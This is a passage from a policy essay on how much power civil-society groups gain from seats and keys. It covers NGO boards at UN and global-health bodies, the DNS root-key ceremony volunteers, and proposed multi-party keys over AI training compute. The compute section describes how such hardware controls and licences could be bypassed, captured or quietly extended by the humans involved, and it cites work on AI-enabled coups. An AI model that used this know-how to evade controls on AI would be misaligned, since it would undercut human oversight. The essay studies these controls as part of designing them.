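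Each NGO rated its influence from 1 to 10 and said how many opportunities it had to be involved, from none to many. Among otherwise similar NGOs at the UN, those with many opportunities rated their influence about 1.6 points higher than those with none. The difference was 3.3 points at UNEP and 3.6 at the three regional organisations. Neither the size of an NGO's staff nor its use of public campaigns made a consistent difference.

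Tallberg and colleagues explain this as an exchange. Officials need expertise and information about what people want, but lack the staff to collect it all. NGOs have this information and want access. They will select facts that help their cause, and officials accept some bias because finding everything out themselves would take more resources. The results from the UN and UNEP fit this explanation, but supplying information made no measurable difference at the regional organisations.

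NGOs at the UN also reported more influence if they took part while officials were formulating or deciding policy. This is a reason to check when a seat-holder receives papers and whether they can add to the agenda.

The same person rated both the NGO's access and its influence, which is a serious weakness in the survey because an optimist might rate both highly. An NGO that is already influential may also get more invitations. NGOs that depend on membership fees had more reason to exaggerate, but the researchers found that they did not rate themselves higher than others. This comparison would not reveal exaggeration that was equally common among all NGOs.

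Some outside evidence supports the ratings. In 19 interviews, UN and government officials mostly attributed NGOs' influence to expertise, information about people's views and informal contacts. The researchers also cite a study of the Danish parliament in which lobby groups' ratings of their own influence agreed fairly well with documentary evidence.

The finding about staff size can be reconciled with MSI Integrity's complaint that NGOs lack resources, because Tallberg and colleagues compared NGOs with one another, whereas MSI Integrity compared them with companies and governments. A small NGO may do as well as a large one at the UN and still be much less prepared than a foreign ministry. The poorest NGOs may also be missing from the survey, since about half of those that did not respond by telephone blamed a lack of resources.

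Access in this survey meant any opportunity to take part, formal or informal, so the survey is better evidence for the value of access in general than for the value of a board seat.

### Who pays the NGO?

A body can weaken a seat by controlling the money its holder depends on. Most of the health partnerships wanted NGOs to run programmes, often with grants from the partnerships themselves. An NGO that opposes the secretariat or a major donor may then put its own staff's jobs at risk. It may hold back without being threatened, and outsiders may see only that its delegate seldom objects.

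The same donor may also sit on several boards. Storeng and de Bengy Puyvallée found that the Gates Foundation had a seat on nine of the 18 boards they studied. An NGO that relies on the foundation's money for work on one disease might therefore hesitate to oppose it on a board that deals with another.

Funding can also divide NGOs. Storeng and de Bengy Puyvallée describe research on three former Soviet countries where the Global Fund paid for advocacy on HIV and drug policy. The NGOs became more professional and governments trusted them more, but competition for grants caused resentment and made it harder for them to campaign together. On a board where civil society needs all its votes to block a motion, such a split could leave it unable to do so.

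Civil-society representatives can't easily refuse funding. According to MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center, they may lack the means to prepare for meetings or attend them. The UNAIDS delegation would struggle without the office that the secretariat pays for. To find out whether an NGO has kept quiet because of its funding, one could compare its public positions before and after a grant, or compare delegates who have grants with those who don't.

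### Who lets the NGO in?

Governments can also keep critics out before they can object. In June 2024, the executive board of the World Health Organization (WHO) voted 17 to 13 to admit the Center for Reproductive Rights, an NGO whose work includes defending abortion rights, into "official relations" with the WHO. This status allowed the NGO to take part in meetings, speak when permitted and collaborate on programmes, but not to vote.

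Ravelo (2024) reported in *WHO board agrees to engage with reproductive rights NGO after split vote* that the opponents came mainly from the African and Eastern Mediterranean regions. They argued that the NGO's work conflicted with their laws, religions and cultures. The board had already delayed the decision for months, and the opponents tried to postpone it again. Poland was concerned that members now defaulted to votes rather than consensus to settle difficult issues.

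The NGO's admission depended on the decision rule. Under consensus, any one of the 13 opponents could have kept it out. If admission had required two-thirds of the votes cast, the NGO would have needed 20 votes, three more than it received. The WHO already gave civil society very little formal power, and KFF lists it as one of three institutions that met none of KFF's measures of inclusion.

The opponents were right that a health agency has to work with governments whose laws differ widely, but official relations do not oblige a government to accept an NGO's views. If any government could exclude NGOs that wanted to change its laws, the remaining NGOs would rarely disagree with governments about anything important.

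The vote also suggests that governments thought even the right to speak without voting was worth contesting. Some may have cared more about the symbolism of admission than about what the NGO would say in meetings. Other NGOs watching the dispute could reasonably have concluded that a controversial position might delay their own admission. If they softened their views before applying, the board would have influenced them without rejecting anyone.

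Rejections are only part of the evidence, so a better check would also include applications that a body postponed or NGOs withdrew, and organisations that decided not to apply.

A secretariat that chooses the civil-society members has similar power. Storeng and de Bengy Puyvallée found that most of the 18 partnerships recruited these members as individuals, with vague criteria or none. Other NGOs have no obvious way to replace someone they did not choose. The researchers could not tell whether the boards excluded more radical groups or whether those groups preferred to stay independent.

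### Does the NGO speak for the people affected?

A seat that gives an NGO influence can still be a token one for the people it is supposed to serve. Three-quarters of the NGO and community board members in the health study came from international NGOs. Many of these organisations are based in cities like Geneva, London or New York, and some have only weak links to the patients whose interests they promote.

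MSI Integrity concluded that NGOs lacked the resources to act as proxies for affected people. MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center also pointed out that "civil society" is a loose term, so someone from a university or an NGO may qualify for a seat without knowing much about the industry or having any connection to the community.

Who holds seats can affect which problems a body takes seriously. MSI Integrity examined eight prominent supply-chain initiatives. More than half encouraged or mentioned a living or fair wage, but only one required companies to pay a living wage by a fixed date. Workers with seats might have pushed harder for a deadline, though companies could still have refused.

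Professional NGOs do have advantages, because the work is highly technical and an experienced policy officer may find a loophole that a farm worker on their first board would miss. But the officer may also settle for wording that matters little to the worker.

A separate seat for affected people, like the one on the Global Fund's board, reduces this risk but can also become a token. MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center warn that superficial inclusion can further disempower the people it is meant to help. One way to check is to ask affected people before a meeting what they want, then compare their answers with what the delegate requested and what the body adopted.

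### Influence that leaves no trace

Tallberg and colleagues define influence as causing an outcome that would not otherwise have happened. By this definition, an NGO can get everything it wanted without any influence, because governments may have wanted the same thing. It can also lose the final vote and still have had influence, if the proposal would have been worse without its objections.

NGOs can easily get too much credit for the Global Fund's fifth funding round or the survival of UNAIDS, because governments with votes also wanted both. Their influence can also be overlooked when others adjust in advance, as a donor might by dropping a clause before anyone objects.

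A delegation's overall success rate is not enough to tell a token seat from an influential one, because governments may already have supported the proposals that passed. Suppose a delegation makes 40 proposals and the body adopts 20, a success rate of 50%. Governments had already supported 18 of the 40, and 17 of those passed. Only three of the other 22 passed, a success rate of about 14%. Those three cases deserve the closest study.

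To judge a civil-society delegation's influence, a researcher needs to know when each government began to support a proposal. If a government supported it only after the delegation lobbied, treating that support as independent would hide the delegation's influence. The researcher would need the governments' earlier statements, every draft, and the messages in which the delegation first raised the issue.

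Early drafts are also the best evidence that someone adjusted in advance. If a clause disappears soon after an NGO objects to it, and no government had opposed the clause by then, the NGO probably influenced its removal. An interview with the official who removed the clause could help confirm this, especially if that official disliked the NGO's position and had no reason to flatter the NGO.

Another way to judge a seat's influence is to compare a delegation's success before and after its powers change. The Global Fund gave the Communities delegation a vote in 2004, when the two NGO delegations already had theirs. If the Communities delegation's amendments then succeeded more often and the NGO delegations' did not, the vote would be a likely cause. Without the NGO delegations for comparison, the improvement might only show that the whole board had become more sympathetic to civil society.

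Disputes between NGOs and powerful members reveal more about a seat's influence than decisions everyone supported. But a researcher who looked only at famous disputes would miss the routine changes that NGOs may obtain without one. A fair sample would include disputes, routine changes and failed proposals.

### Is a weak seat worth having?

The case for accepting a weak seat is that influence often begins before anyone votes. An NGO that attends the meetings learns what governments are planning, gets to know the people who write the drafts and can raise a subject that officials had ignored. One government representative told Tallberg and colleagues that it was essential to have access to as many discussions among states as possible.

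The Petrie-Flom Center's *Global Health & Human Rights* (2021) argues that the arrangements at the Global Fund and UNAIDS have made community input harder to ignore. Community representatives at both bodies can draw on networks of sex workers, women's groups, trade unions and others in every region. The argument is more persuasive for the Global Fund, whose representatives also have votes and places on powerful committees, than for UNAIDS.

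Even MSI Integrity accepts that initiatives shared by companies and NGOs can be good places to build trust, experiment and learn. But it objects to relying on them to make companies respect human rights, which it thinks requires regulation.

Critics reply that taking part does not necessarily bring power. MSI Integrity's *Rethinking MSIs* gives examples such as advisory bodies, online comments and formal statements to a meeting where the speaker has no vote. An organisation can consult in all these ways and still do what it had already planned. Storeng and de Bengy Puyvallée cite a warning that one of the main effects of civil society's participation may be to give such partnerships legitimacy they have not earned.

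This legitimacy can do harm if it makes other action seem unnecessary. By 2020, at least 16 of 23 national plans on business and human rights referred to multistakeholder initiatives, according to MSI Integrity. A government could cite such a scheme and the NGOs on its board as a reason not to pass a law. The NGOs might have helped delay the regulation they wanted, even if they opposed the scheme's weakest decisions from inside.

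Winning a seat also takes effort that an NGO could use elsewhere. In *Fighting the Same Fight Again*, AVAC, an HIV prevention advocacy group, complains that campaigners have to fight at each new health body for at least two voting seats and for consultation before decisions. The repeated campaigns suggest that success at the Global Fund has not made such seats normal in global health.

A seat with little influence is easier to justify if the NGO holding it can publish dissent, because the body then cannot easily present the NGO's attendance as agreement. If confidentiality rules or dependence on the body's money prevent the NGO from speaking publicly, its presence may help the body more than the people the NGO represents.

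## What can be learned from the volunteers who hold keys to the internet's root?

The volunteers who help unlock the root key of the internet's address system show that outsiders can be dependable keyholders for many years. We can learn much less from them about whether an outsider would use a key to refuse something, because their job is to follow a published procedure. They have no seat on a governing body or vote on policy.

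When someone types in a web address, their computer looks up the name in the Domain Name System (DNS). The root zone, at the top of this system, lists the servers responsible for each ending, such as .org or .jp. A security extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures, which let software check that nobody altered an answer in transit. Every such check leads back to one cryptographic key, the root key signing key.

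ICANN, a Californian non-profit, coordinates the system. Its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers keeps the root key and publishes documents about it under an older name, IANA. The company Verisign holds a second, working key, which it uses to sign the root zone itself. About four times a year, IANA uses the root key to sign Verisign's next working keys at a recorded event called a ceremony. IANA invites outsiders to take part so that the wider internet community will have more confidence in the system, according to its *Call for volunteers as Trusted Community Representatives*.

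### Two kinds of volunteer

Crypto officers enable routine signing, while recovery key share holders are needed only if IANA has to restore the root key from a backup. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists seven recovery key share holders and 14 crypto officers, who come from 13 countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka. The thresholds in the table come from IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025).

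| | Crypto officers | Recovery key share holders |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 14, seven for each of two sites | 7 |
| What each one keeps | A metal key to a deposit box in IANA's safe | A credential in a tamper-evident bag |
| Needed to act | 3 of the 7 at a site | 5 of 7 |
| Refusals that stop the action | 5 at one site, 10 to stop both sites | 3 |

An officer has less control than a recovery holder. The smart card that helps activate the equipment stays in the deposit box in IANA's building, and the officer takes home only the key to the box. A recovery holder keeps the credential itself wherever they choose.

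IANA selects the volunteers from people who apply. Its *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* bars anyone from an organisation affiliated with ICANN, Public Technical Identifiers or Verisign. The volunteers are unpaid but can ask for travel costs and a stipend. IANA may dismiss an officer who attends no ceremony in a year, and may retire one who has served for more than five years. It has 12 backup volunteers who could fill a vacancy. On the Global Fund board, by contrast, the NGOs choose their own member, so the Fund's staff cannot replace a troublesome one.

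### Why seven people have to be there

Using the root key takes at least seven people in four roles: a ceremony administrator, an internal witness, two safe security controllers and three crypto officers. IANA says it chose these combinations so that, if 5% of the people it trusts are dishonest, the chance that a dishonest group could collude is below one in a million.

The volunteers alone would not meet that target. The chance that at least three of a site's seven officers are dishonest is

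Σ C(7, i) × 0.05^i × 0.95^(7−i), for i from 3 to 7,

which is about 0.38%, or 1 in 270. The two controllers come from two separate pairs, and the chance that a pair contains at least one dishonest person is 9.75%. If there is only one administrator and one witness, the chance for the whole group is 0.0038 × 0.0975² × 0.05², or about 1 in 11 million.

This calculation assumes that one person's dishonesty doesn't make anyone else's more likely. That is doubtful for the administrator, the witness and the controllers, who normally work for ICANN or its affiliate and could all come under pressure from the same manager or government. If all four gave in, the officers would be the only remaining safeguard. This is the best argument for having outsiders among the keyholders, and it applies even if they never judge what they are signing.

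### One ceremony, step by step

A routine ceremony takes about three hours, according to *Key Signing Ceremony scheduling*, a copy of IANA's timetable.

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign prepares a file of the public keys that need signatures for the next quarter and sends it to IANA, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains.
2. IANA publishes a script. On the day, the participants pass through security and take their seats, and a live broadcast begins.
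3. The administrator and the internal witness together open the safe room. The two controllers open the safes, which contain the deposit boxes and the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores the root key.
4. Three officers open their boxes and take out their smart cards. Each box needs two keys, the officer's and the administrator's, according to Stackscale's *Root DNSSEC KSK ceremony*.
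5. The cards go into the device one at a time, with a PIN, to activate the root key.
6. The device signs the file, and IANA returns the result to Verisign.
7. Three cards deactivate the key, preferably ones that did not activate it.

The officers also watch for departures from the script. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* says they give feedback during the ceremony and report back to the internet community on how it went. Others can check those reports for the ceremony in Culpeper, Virginia, on 12 November 2026 against the annotated script, computer logs and footage from three audit cameras, which IANA published afterwards (IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026)). Few governing bodies with NGO seats are nearly as open.

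### The safe that would not open

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, California, staff doing routine maintenance found a fault that blocked access to one of the safes. Davies, who headed IANA's operations, postponed the ceremony in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) and noted that IANA had a complete replica of the site in Virginia.

The volunteers helped plan what came next. *Update on Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020) reports that staff had briefed them on the proposed repair and discussed new dates with them. Work on the safe began on Friday morning and continued into Saturday, when staff opened it and began fitting a new lock. Davies then scheduled the ceremony for midnight UTC, about three days late (Davies, 2020, *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*).

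The delay did no harm because IANA signs keys well ahead of time. Keyholders who had to approve each action on the day it was taken would not have had that spare time.

### When the volunteers could not travel

The pandemic was a harder test. Without another ceremony, computers that check DNSSEC signatures would have begun to reject DNS answers in July 2020, according to Domain Incite (2020). The next ceremony was due in April in Virginia, but the staff were in California and the officers could not safely fly to either place.

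IANA moved the ceremony to California and cut attendance to a minimum. Four volunteers sent in their deposit-box keys, which staff used on their behalf, as Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reported. The ceremony produced signatures covering nine months instead of three, to delay the next ceremony.

This kept the system running, but for one day ICANN's side controlled every part of a process designed to require outsiders. The volunteers had at least agreed to part with their keys. IANA had also considered drilling open three of the deposit boxes, according to The Register (2020), and that would not have required the volunteers' consent.

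The current rules still leave such decisions to the operators. In a declared emergency, IANA may depart from its normal controls if its management consents and it documents and announces the changes. For signing further ahead than usual, IANA and Verisign must agree and their executives must approve. Neither case requires the volunteers' approval.

### Replacing the root key

The volunteers' absence did delay the second replacement of the root key. ICANN had first replaced the key in October 2018, a year later than planned, and its *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) described the disruption as minimal. ICANN began preparing the second replacement in 2020 and intended to make the switch in 2021.

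According to ICANN slides published by NOG.fi, a network operators' group, this did not happen because the volunteers could not travel. Face-to-face ceremonies resumed in 2022. ICANN generated a new key in 2023 but abandoned it because the hardware was reaching the end of its life. It generated another in 2024.

ICANN used stand-ins for routine signing but apparently waited for the volunteers before creating a new key, which it could do because the old key still worked. The volunteers didn't intend this delay, but it is the closest they have come on record to stopping something.

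The switch finally took place on 11 October 2026. Four days later ICANN said that it had gone as planned, but that it was investigating reports that some systems were affected (JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026)). Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major outages. One administrator reported that mail had stopped on servers with older software, and a home router owner found that the device recognised only the old key.

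IANA had prepared to return to the old key if the change to the new one went wrong. The logs of its August ceremony, listed in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), include signatures for both moves. IANA plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

Wessels and Arends wrote in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, a progress report from before the switch, that the process had "gone smoothly and predictably". They work for Verisign and ICANN, and their description fits the period since early 2025 better than it fits the five-year delay.

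### Could the volunteers use their keys to object?

The volunteers' keys are badly suited to political protest. An officer who thought ICANN was wrong to remove a country's domain from the root zone would not be asked to approve the removal. IANA checks the request, and Verisign makes the change and signs the new zone with a working key that the officers may have helped to authorise months earlier. The officer could object only by refusing to help with the next quarter's keys, which would affect every domain alike.

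One officer's refusal would not stop even that. Blocking it at one site would take refusals from five of the seven officers there, and IANA could then use the other site. If five refused at each site, IANA could still replace them or declare an emergency.

As a last resort, IANA could replace the root key itself. Its plan for a lost key assumes that Verisign will have signatures for at least 33 more days. IANA would publish a new key within 48 hours and give operators at least 30 days to install it. Any system that checks signatures would stop working if it did not have the new key in time. Since ICANN spent almost two years introducing its latest key, a rushed replacement would probably cause a lot of damage. The volunteers could therefore seriously harm ICANN if nearly all of them acted together, but they could not keep control of the system.

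It is unclear whether any volunteer has ever refused. IANA lists 19 former officers and recovery holders with their dates of service but gives no reasons for their departures. A refusal in the ceremony room would be on camera, but someone who objected privately and said they were too busy to come would look like any other absentee.

The United States government once considered a design that would have shared more power. In *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a 2008 diagram, several organisations each hold a share of the root key and carry out the operator's duties together. Under the system ICANN adopted, one operator holds the key and the outsiders help to unlock it.

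### The community that can reject a board decision

ICANN has a separate body, the Empowered Community, for disputes about policy and governance. Its five constituencies represent address registries, country-code domains, generic domains, governments and ordinary internet users. It has nine powers over ICANN's board and organisation, according to the NRO, which represents the address registries. The At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC) represents users and has as much say as the governments' committee.

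One of these powers is to reject certain board decisions, including changes to ICANN's bylaws. Once the board gives notice of a decision, anyone has 21 days to ask one of the constituencies to petition against it. If that constituency agrees, it must find at least one other to support the petition. After a community forum, three of the five constituencies must back rejection for it to succeed. ALAC can start the process alone, but it needs the support of one other constituency to advance a petition and two others to reject the decision.

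The board's decision stands unless three constituencies act against it. A presentation by ICANN explains that, for a few other decisions, the board needs three constituencies to approve.

ALAC tried to use the power of rejection in 2026. According to ASO's *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* (2026), the board approved a bylaws amendment on 3 May allowing a temporary pause in ICANN's "Specific Reviews". Specific Reviews are periodic examinations of matters such as ICANN's accountability. ALAC filed its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) on 29 May, three days before the deadline.

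No other constituency supported the petition, and the attempt ended on 9 June (Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026)). BTW Media's *The Empowered Community that is not a member* reports that the address registries' constituency said its members had submitted no support for it. The petition therefore never reached the forum or the final decision.

Such challenges usually don't get even this far. When the board changed the bylaws in 2023, for example, nobody petitioned any of the constituencies (Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2023)). The Empowered Community is not known to have ever rejected a board decision.

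The year before, ALAC had also failed with a different power, a request that the board reconsider a decision. ALAC wanted ICANN to stop delaying a review of ICANN's accountability and transparency, which was already more than a year late. Domain Incite reported that ALAC was the first constituency to begin such a request since ICANN became independent of the US government in 2016. The request needed three supporters and no more than one objector, but it got no support, and the country-code constituency objected.

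The thresholds alone do not explain both defeats. The country-code constituency argued that ICANN's constant self-review was broken and getting worse, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails*. If other constituencies agreed, the users' representatives lost because their colleagues thought they were wrong, and a lower threshold would have let one constituency hold up a change that the others wanted or could accept.

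## How could a civil-society key over AI compute be designed?

A civil-society key over AI compute would probably work best as three keys held by separate organisations, with any two organisations required to sign. One organisation could then leave, lose its key or fall under someone else's control without halting the system or giving away the veto. Nobody has built such a system, and none of the main proposals appears to name an NGO as a keyholder.

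### Who would hold the keys

The idea of sharing control over a computation predates the current debate about AI chips. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls it "shareable execution control". The paper's simplest example is a computer that runs a program only after several users have entered their passwords.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to large training runs. Modified chips would start a job only after every required party had signed it. A precedent is the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that needs several authorised people to open it. The paper describes the mechanism as speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. For use within one country, it suggests regulators, independent auditors or an international body as key holders.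 An auditor can be a non-profit, so an NGO with the right expertise might qualify.

The most detailed design is in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors what enters and leaves the chip. This "guarantee processor" could count how much computation went into a model, prove the total to an outsider without revealing the model, and refuse work that broke its rules. Anyone from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states" could set those rules.

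A companion study, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), considers who would approve changes to the rules. In its basic version, a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must all sign each change. Smaller states could share one approver's key, much as countries share seats on the Global Fund board. If the system used votes instead, large multinational companies might have enough leverage to bargain for a vote. NGOs don't make chips and buy few of them, so they would have to get a key by persuasion or by law.

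The best reason to give civil-society groups a key over AI compute may come from a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize power, perhaps with the heads of a company and a government working together. Forethought's summary of the report, *AI-enabled coups*, recommends that developers disclose how they use compute and share AI capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has sole access to them. These measures could help an outsider learn of a suspicious training run, but would not let them stop it.

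*The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) goes further on who should have power, calling for stakeholder groups, including civil society and affected communities, to share in binding decisions about high-risk uses of AI and to have veto rights. It does not connect these vetoes to keys over compute.

The proposals from 2026 have not closed this gap. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which states ban training above a set amount of compute and gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centres. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) complain that independent evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything. They would first ask companies to publish who can halt a system. A contract giving an outsider that power would come later, followed by a law.

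### What exists today

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI through its chips and put multi-party control of training runs in the lowest of four categories, "speculative". No prototype exists. Engineers have not settled how to manage the keys, how much delay the approvals would add, or what should happen when a keyholder doesn't reply. Nobody has settled who should choose the keyholders either.

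Some of the technology for such a key is further along than the rest. Nvidia's H100 chip can already prove which firmware it is running, but its protected mode did not yet support work spread over several chips, and the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands. A key for large runs also needs a trustworthy way to measure their size. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such metering, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

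A weaker version could start sooner. Sastry and colleagues point out that software in a data centre can enforce rules too, and that many cloud companies already run something similar. An operator could set its software to reject large jobs that lack an NGO's signature. But the operator could switch the check off, so the NGO would need a contract it could enforce in court and inspectors to verify that the check was still running. Ansari rates physical inspection as usable now.

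*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise treats the sealed enclosures as conceptual. It recommends also working on simpler measures, such as licences that chips need to keep running and limits on how many chips can work together at full speed.

Another approach would divide the model instead of restricting access to the chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes splitting a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, among several parties so that none can train or use it without the rest. If a civil-society body held one part, its refusal would be harder to get around. The method is still an open research problem.

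### Starting a run, halting it and changing the rules

A key that authorises training runs would require the least work from the keyholder. Belfield (2025) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that only a few companies can do the largest training runs, and that each does one or two a year. If five companies each did two, the keyholder would get ten requests a year, which even a small NGO could study properly. But the keyholder would have to judge each run from a plan, because the model would not exist yet.

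The owner of a chip controls what information reaches it and can block an order to halt a run. As Petrie and colleagues explain, the only reliable off-switch is therefore a licence that expires unless the keyholders renew it. With weekly licences, a 90-day run would need 13, and a refusal would take up to seven days to have an effect. Monthly licences would reduce the number to three, but a run could then continue for up to 30 days after the NGO found a problem. Signing licences in advance, as IANA did with the internet's root key during the pandemic, would save work, but the keyholders would give up control until those licences ran out.

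The power to change the rules matters most in the long run, because the rules determine who holds keys, how many keyholders must sign and which runs need approval. An NGO that could veto any run but had no say over the rules could lose its veto at the next update.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a basic version in which each set of rules expires after a period such as three months, and chips lock down if they don't receive a new set. One approver could lock everyone's chips by refusing to sign new rules, so a majority can extend the old ones. If an NGO were one of five approvers, it could block its own removal, but it would need two allies to let the rules expire.

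The NGO could not tighten the rules by itself. When every approver must agree to a new restriction, the approver most willing to take risks decides how strict the system can become. The European Union's veto in the Kimberley Process likewise does not let it tighten the rules alone.

### Five keyholders and three designs

Suppose two governments, a developer, a data-centre operator and an NGO each hold a key to large training runs. The table shows three ways to count their signatures. The third adds two NGOs, making seven keyholders.

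| Design | Signatures a run needs | Refusals by which civil society can block |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary key | Any 3 of the 5 | The NGO and two other keyholders |
| Mandatory key | The NGO and any 2 of the other 4 | The NGO alone |
| Shared veto | Any 2 of the 3 NGOs, and any 2 of the other 4 | Two NGOs |

The ordinary key follows the formula for a blocking minority, n − k + 1, which gives three. (*International Security Applications* puts the number at n − k, which is one too few, since two refusals out of five still leave three keyholders to sign.)

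An ordinary key would often be useless to the NGO, and sometimes worse than useless. The developer wants its run and the operator earns money from it, so both will usually sign, and either government can then supply the third signature without the NGO. If both governments refuse, the NGO's signature would let the two companies go ahead anyway. The key would therefore matter mainly for overruling governments, and the companies would have good reason to court the NGO.

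The next table shows the effects of four events under each design, assuming the number of signatures stays the same. Someone "captures" an NGO if they control how it signs, whether by bribery, threats, a court order or theft of the key.

| Event | Ordinary key | Mandatory key | Shared veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| An NGO walks out | Runs continue if three of the other four sign | All new runs stop | Runs continue if both remaining NGOs sign |
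| It loses its key | The same as a walkout | All new runs stop until it gets a new key | The same as a walkout |
| Someone captures it | The captor controls one of the three signatures a run needs | The captor can stop every run, or remove civil society's check by always signing | The captor needs a second NGO to do either |
| The others agree to bypass it | Any three of them sign | They must change the rules or use other hardware | They can win over the other two NGOs, change the rules or use other hardware |

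A missing signature has the same effect as a refusal, so an NGO that walks out still counts as refusing every run. Under the ordinary key, the two governments could then block a run without a third refusal. Under a mandatory key, a walkout would be extremely powerful, but the NGO could probably use it only once, because the other keyholders would have strong reason to find a way around it before the next dispute.

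The shared veto still works if one NGO leaves, but each remaining NGO could then block runs alone, and a second departure would stop all runs.

Three keys also offer better protection against accidents. Suppose each NGO has a 5% chance of being unable to sign when a request arrives. A single mandatory key would then delay one request in 20. Under the shared veto, at least two of the three would have to be unavailable, and the chance of that is

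3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³,

or about 0.7%, which is one request in 138. The same calculation applies to capture. If an intruder has a 5% chance of capturing each NGO, the chance of capturing two or more is also 0.7%.

These figures, like the calculation for the root-key ceremony, assume that failures are independent. Three NGOs that shared a funder, a home country or a security software supplier could fail together. A government with its own key could pressure all the NGOs in its territory and so control several keys.

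A stolen key can be worse than a lost one, because the NGO may not notice that someone has copied it. A public log of every signature would at least let the NGO spot approvals it never gave.

A log would also help against a secret bypass. *International Security Applications* describes how approvers could agree on strict new rules while a few of them quietly extended the old ones for certain data centres. The chips there could not detect that newer rules existed. Chips could report which rules they were following, but an owner could smuggle some chips to a secret site and claim they had gone missing in transit. Another remedy is to keep each approver's key inside a device that numbers everything it signs, so that a hidden signature would leave a gap in the sequence. The detailed design of such a device still needs research.

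### Why a key is not a small board seat

The designers of a key must decide what happens when a keyholder doesn't answer a request by the deadline. A chair can ask a silent board member what they think, but a chip cannot distinguish a keyholder who is refusing from one who is ill. Counting silence as approval would reduce the key to a right to object, while counting it as refusal would let one overworked NGO hold up everyone. The request could instead pass to an alternate, who would have a few more days to answer.

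A key alone gives no right to amend a proposal, so an NGO that wants a developer to run another safety test has to negotiate for the test before it signs. The NGO would be in a similar position to EITI's civil-society members before Ethiopia's admission, when Ethiopia still needed something from them.

A developer could say that it needs a run immediately to defend its customers against a cyberattack. The keyholders could agree beforehand on an emergency category for such requests, with a small compute limit and a licence that lasts a few days. They would also need to decide who may declare an emergency. The operators of the internet's root key can declare one without the volunteers' consent, and a similar rule here would let the companies bypass the NGO's key whenever they considered a run urgent.

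Secrecy is a harder problem because a keyholder needs to know what a run is for, and Sastry and colleagues warn that the details may be commercially sensitive or expose private information. They suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. A developer might use one to prove that a run stays below a compute limit, but it is much harder to express a model's safety as a statement that a machine can check.

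For such questions, Petrie and colleagues describe a more old-fashioned arrangement in which a representative reads the detailed records in a controlled room, with the developer watching, and takes away only what they can remember. An NGO could do this if it had staff who understood the records. For a military run, those staff might also need security clearances, which a government could refuse or withdraw. Without clearances, the NGO would have to sign without knowing what it had approved, or block the run without being able to explain why.

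### Five choices to test before relying on a key

Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop something "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it. They ask for a named person who holds the power, a start date, a number that others can measure, and evidence that a stop has worked. The obvious test for a compute key is a drill in which the NGO withholds its signature from a harmless job, without warning the operator, and independent observers check whether the chips stay idle.

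The drill should cover every action that might need the NGO's consent, including rule changes, emergency declarations and key replacements. In the Kimberley Process, the diamond trade continued after NGOs left because no certificate required their approval. The veto does not work if a run can start while the civil-society keys are in a safe, whatever the contract says.

A keyholder needs funding that the people it might refuse cannot cut. At UNAIDS, the secretariat pays for the office that supports the NGO delegates. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, describes Facebook's Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Facebook provided more than $200 million for the board but decided what it could review. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the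 speech rules without consulting it. NGOs with keys would need a fixed list of the runs that required their signatures, as well as a budget that others could not cut after a refusal. An outsider could check whether either changed in the year after a refusal.

Other civil-society organisations should choose the keyholders. A developer or government could choose an NGO that always signed, and ICANN's staff can already replace the root-key volunteers. But if a single coalition runs the selection, as critics could say of Publish What You Pay at EITI, outsiders may struggle to get in. With three keys, three different constituencies could each choose a holder. One of them could represent an affected community, though it is hard to say which community that would be when the technology affects nearly everyone. No one outside a constituency should be able to remove its holder after the holder has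 refused a run.

An NGO that refuses a run should be able to say so at once, without being bound by a confidentiality rule like the one for Kimberley observers. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a useful limit on secrecy for records of AI decisions, which lets governments classify a record's contents but never its existence. Under a similar rule, the public could learn that an NGO had approved or refused a military run even if the reasons stayed secret.

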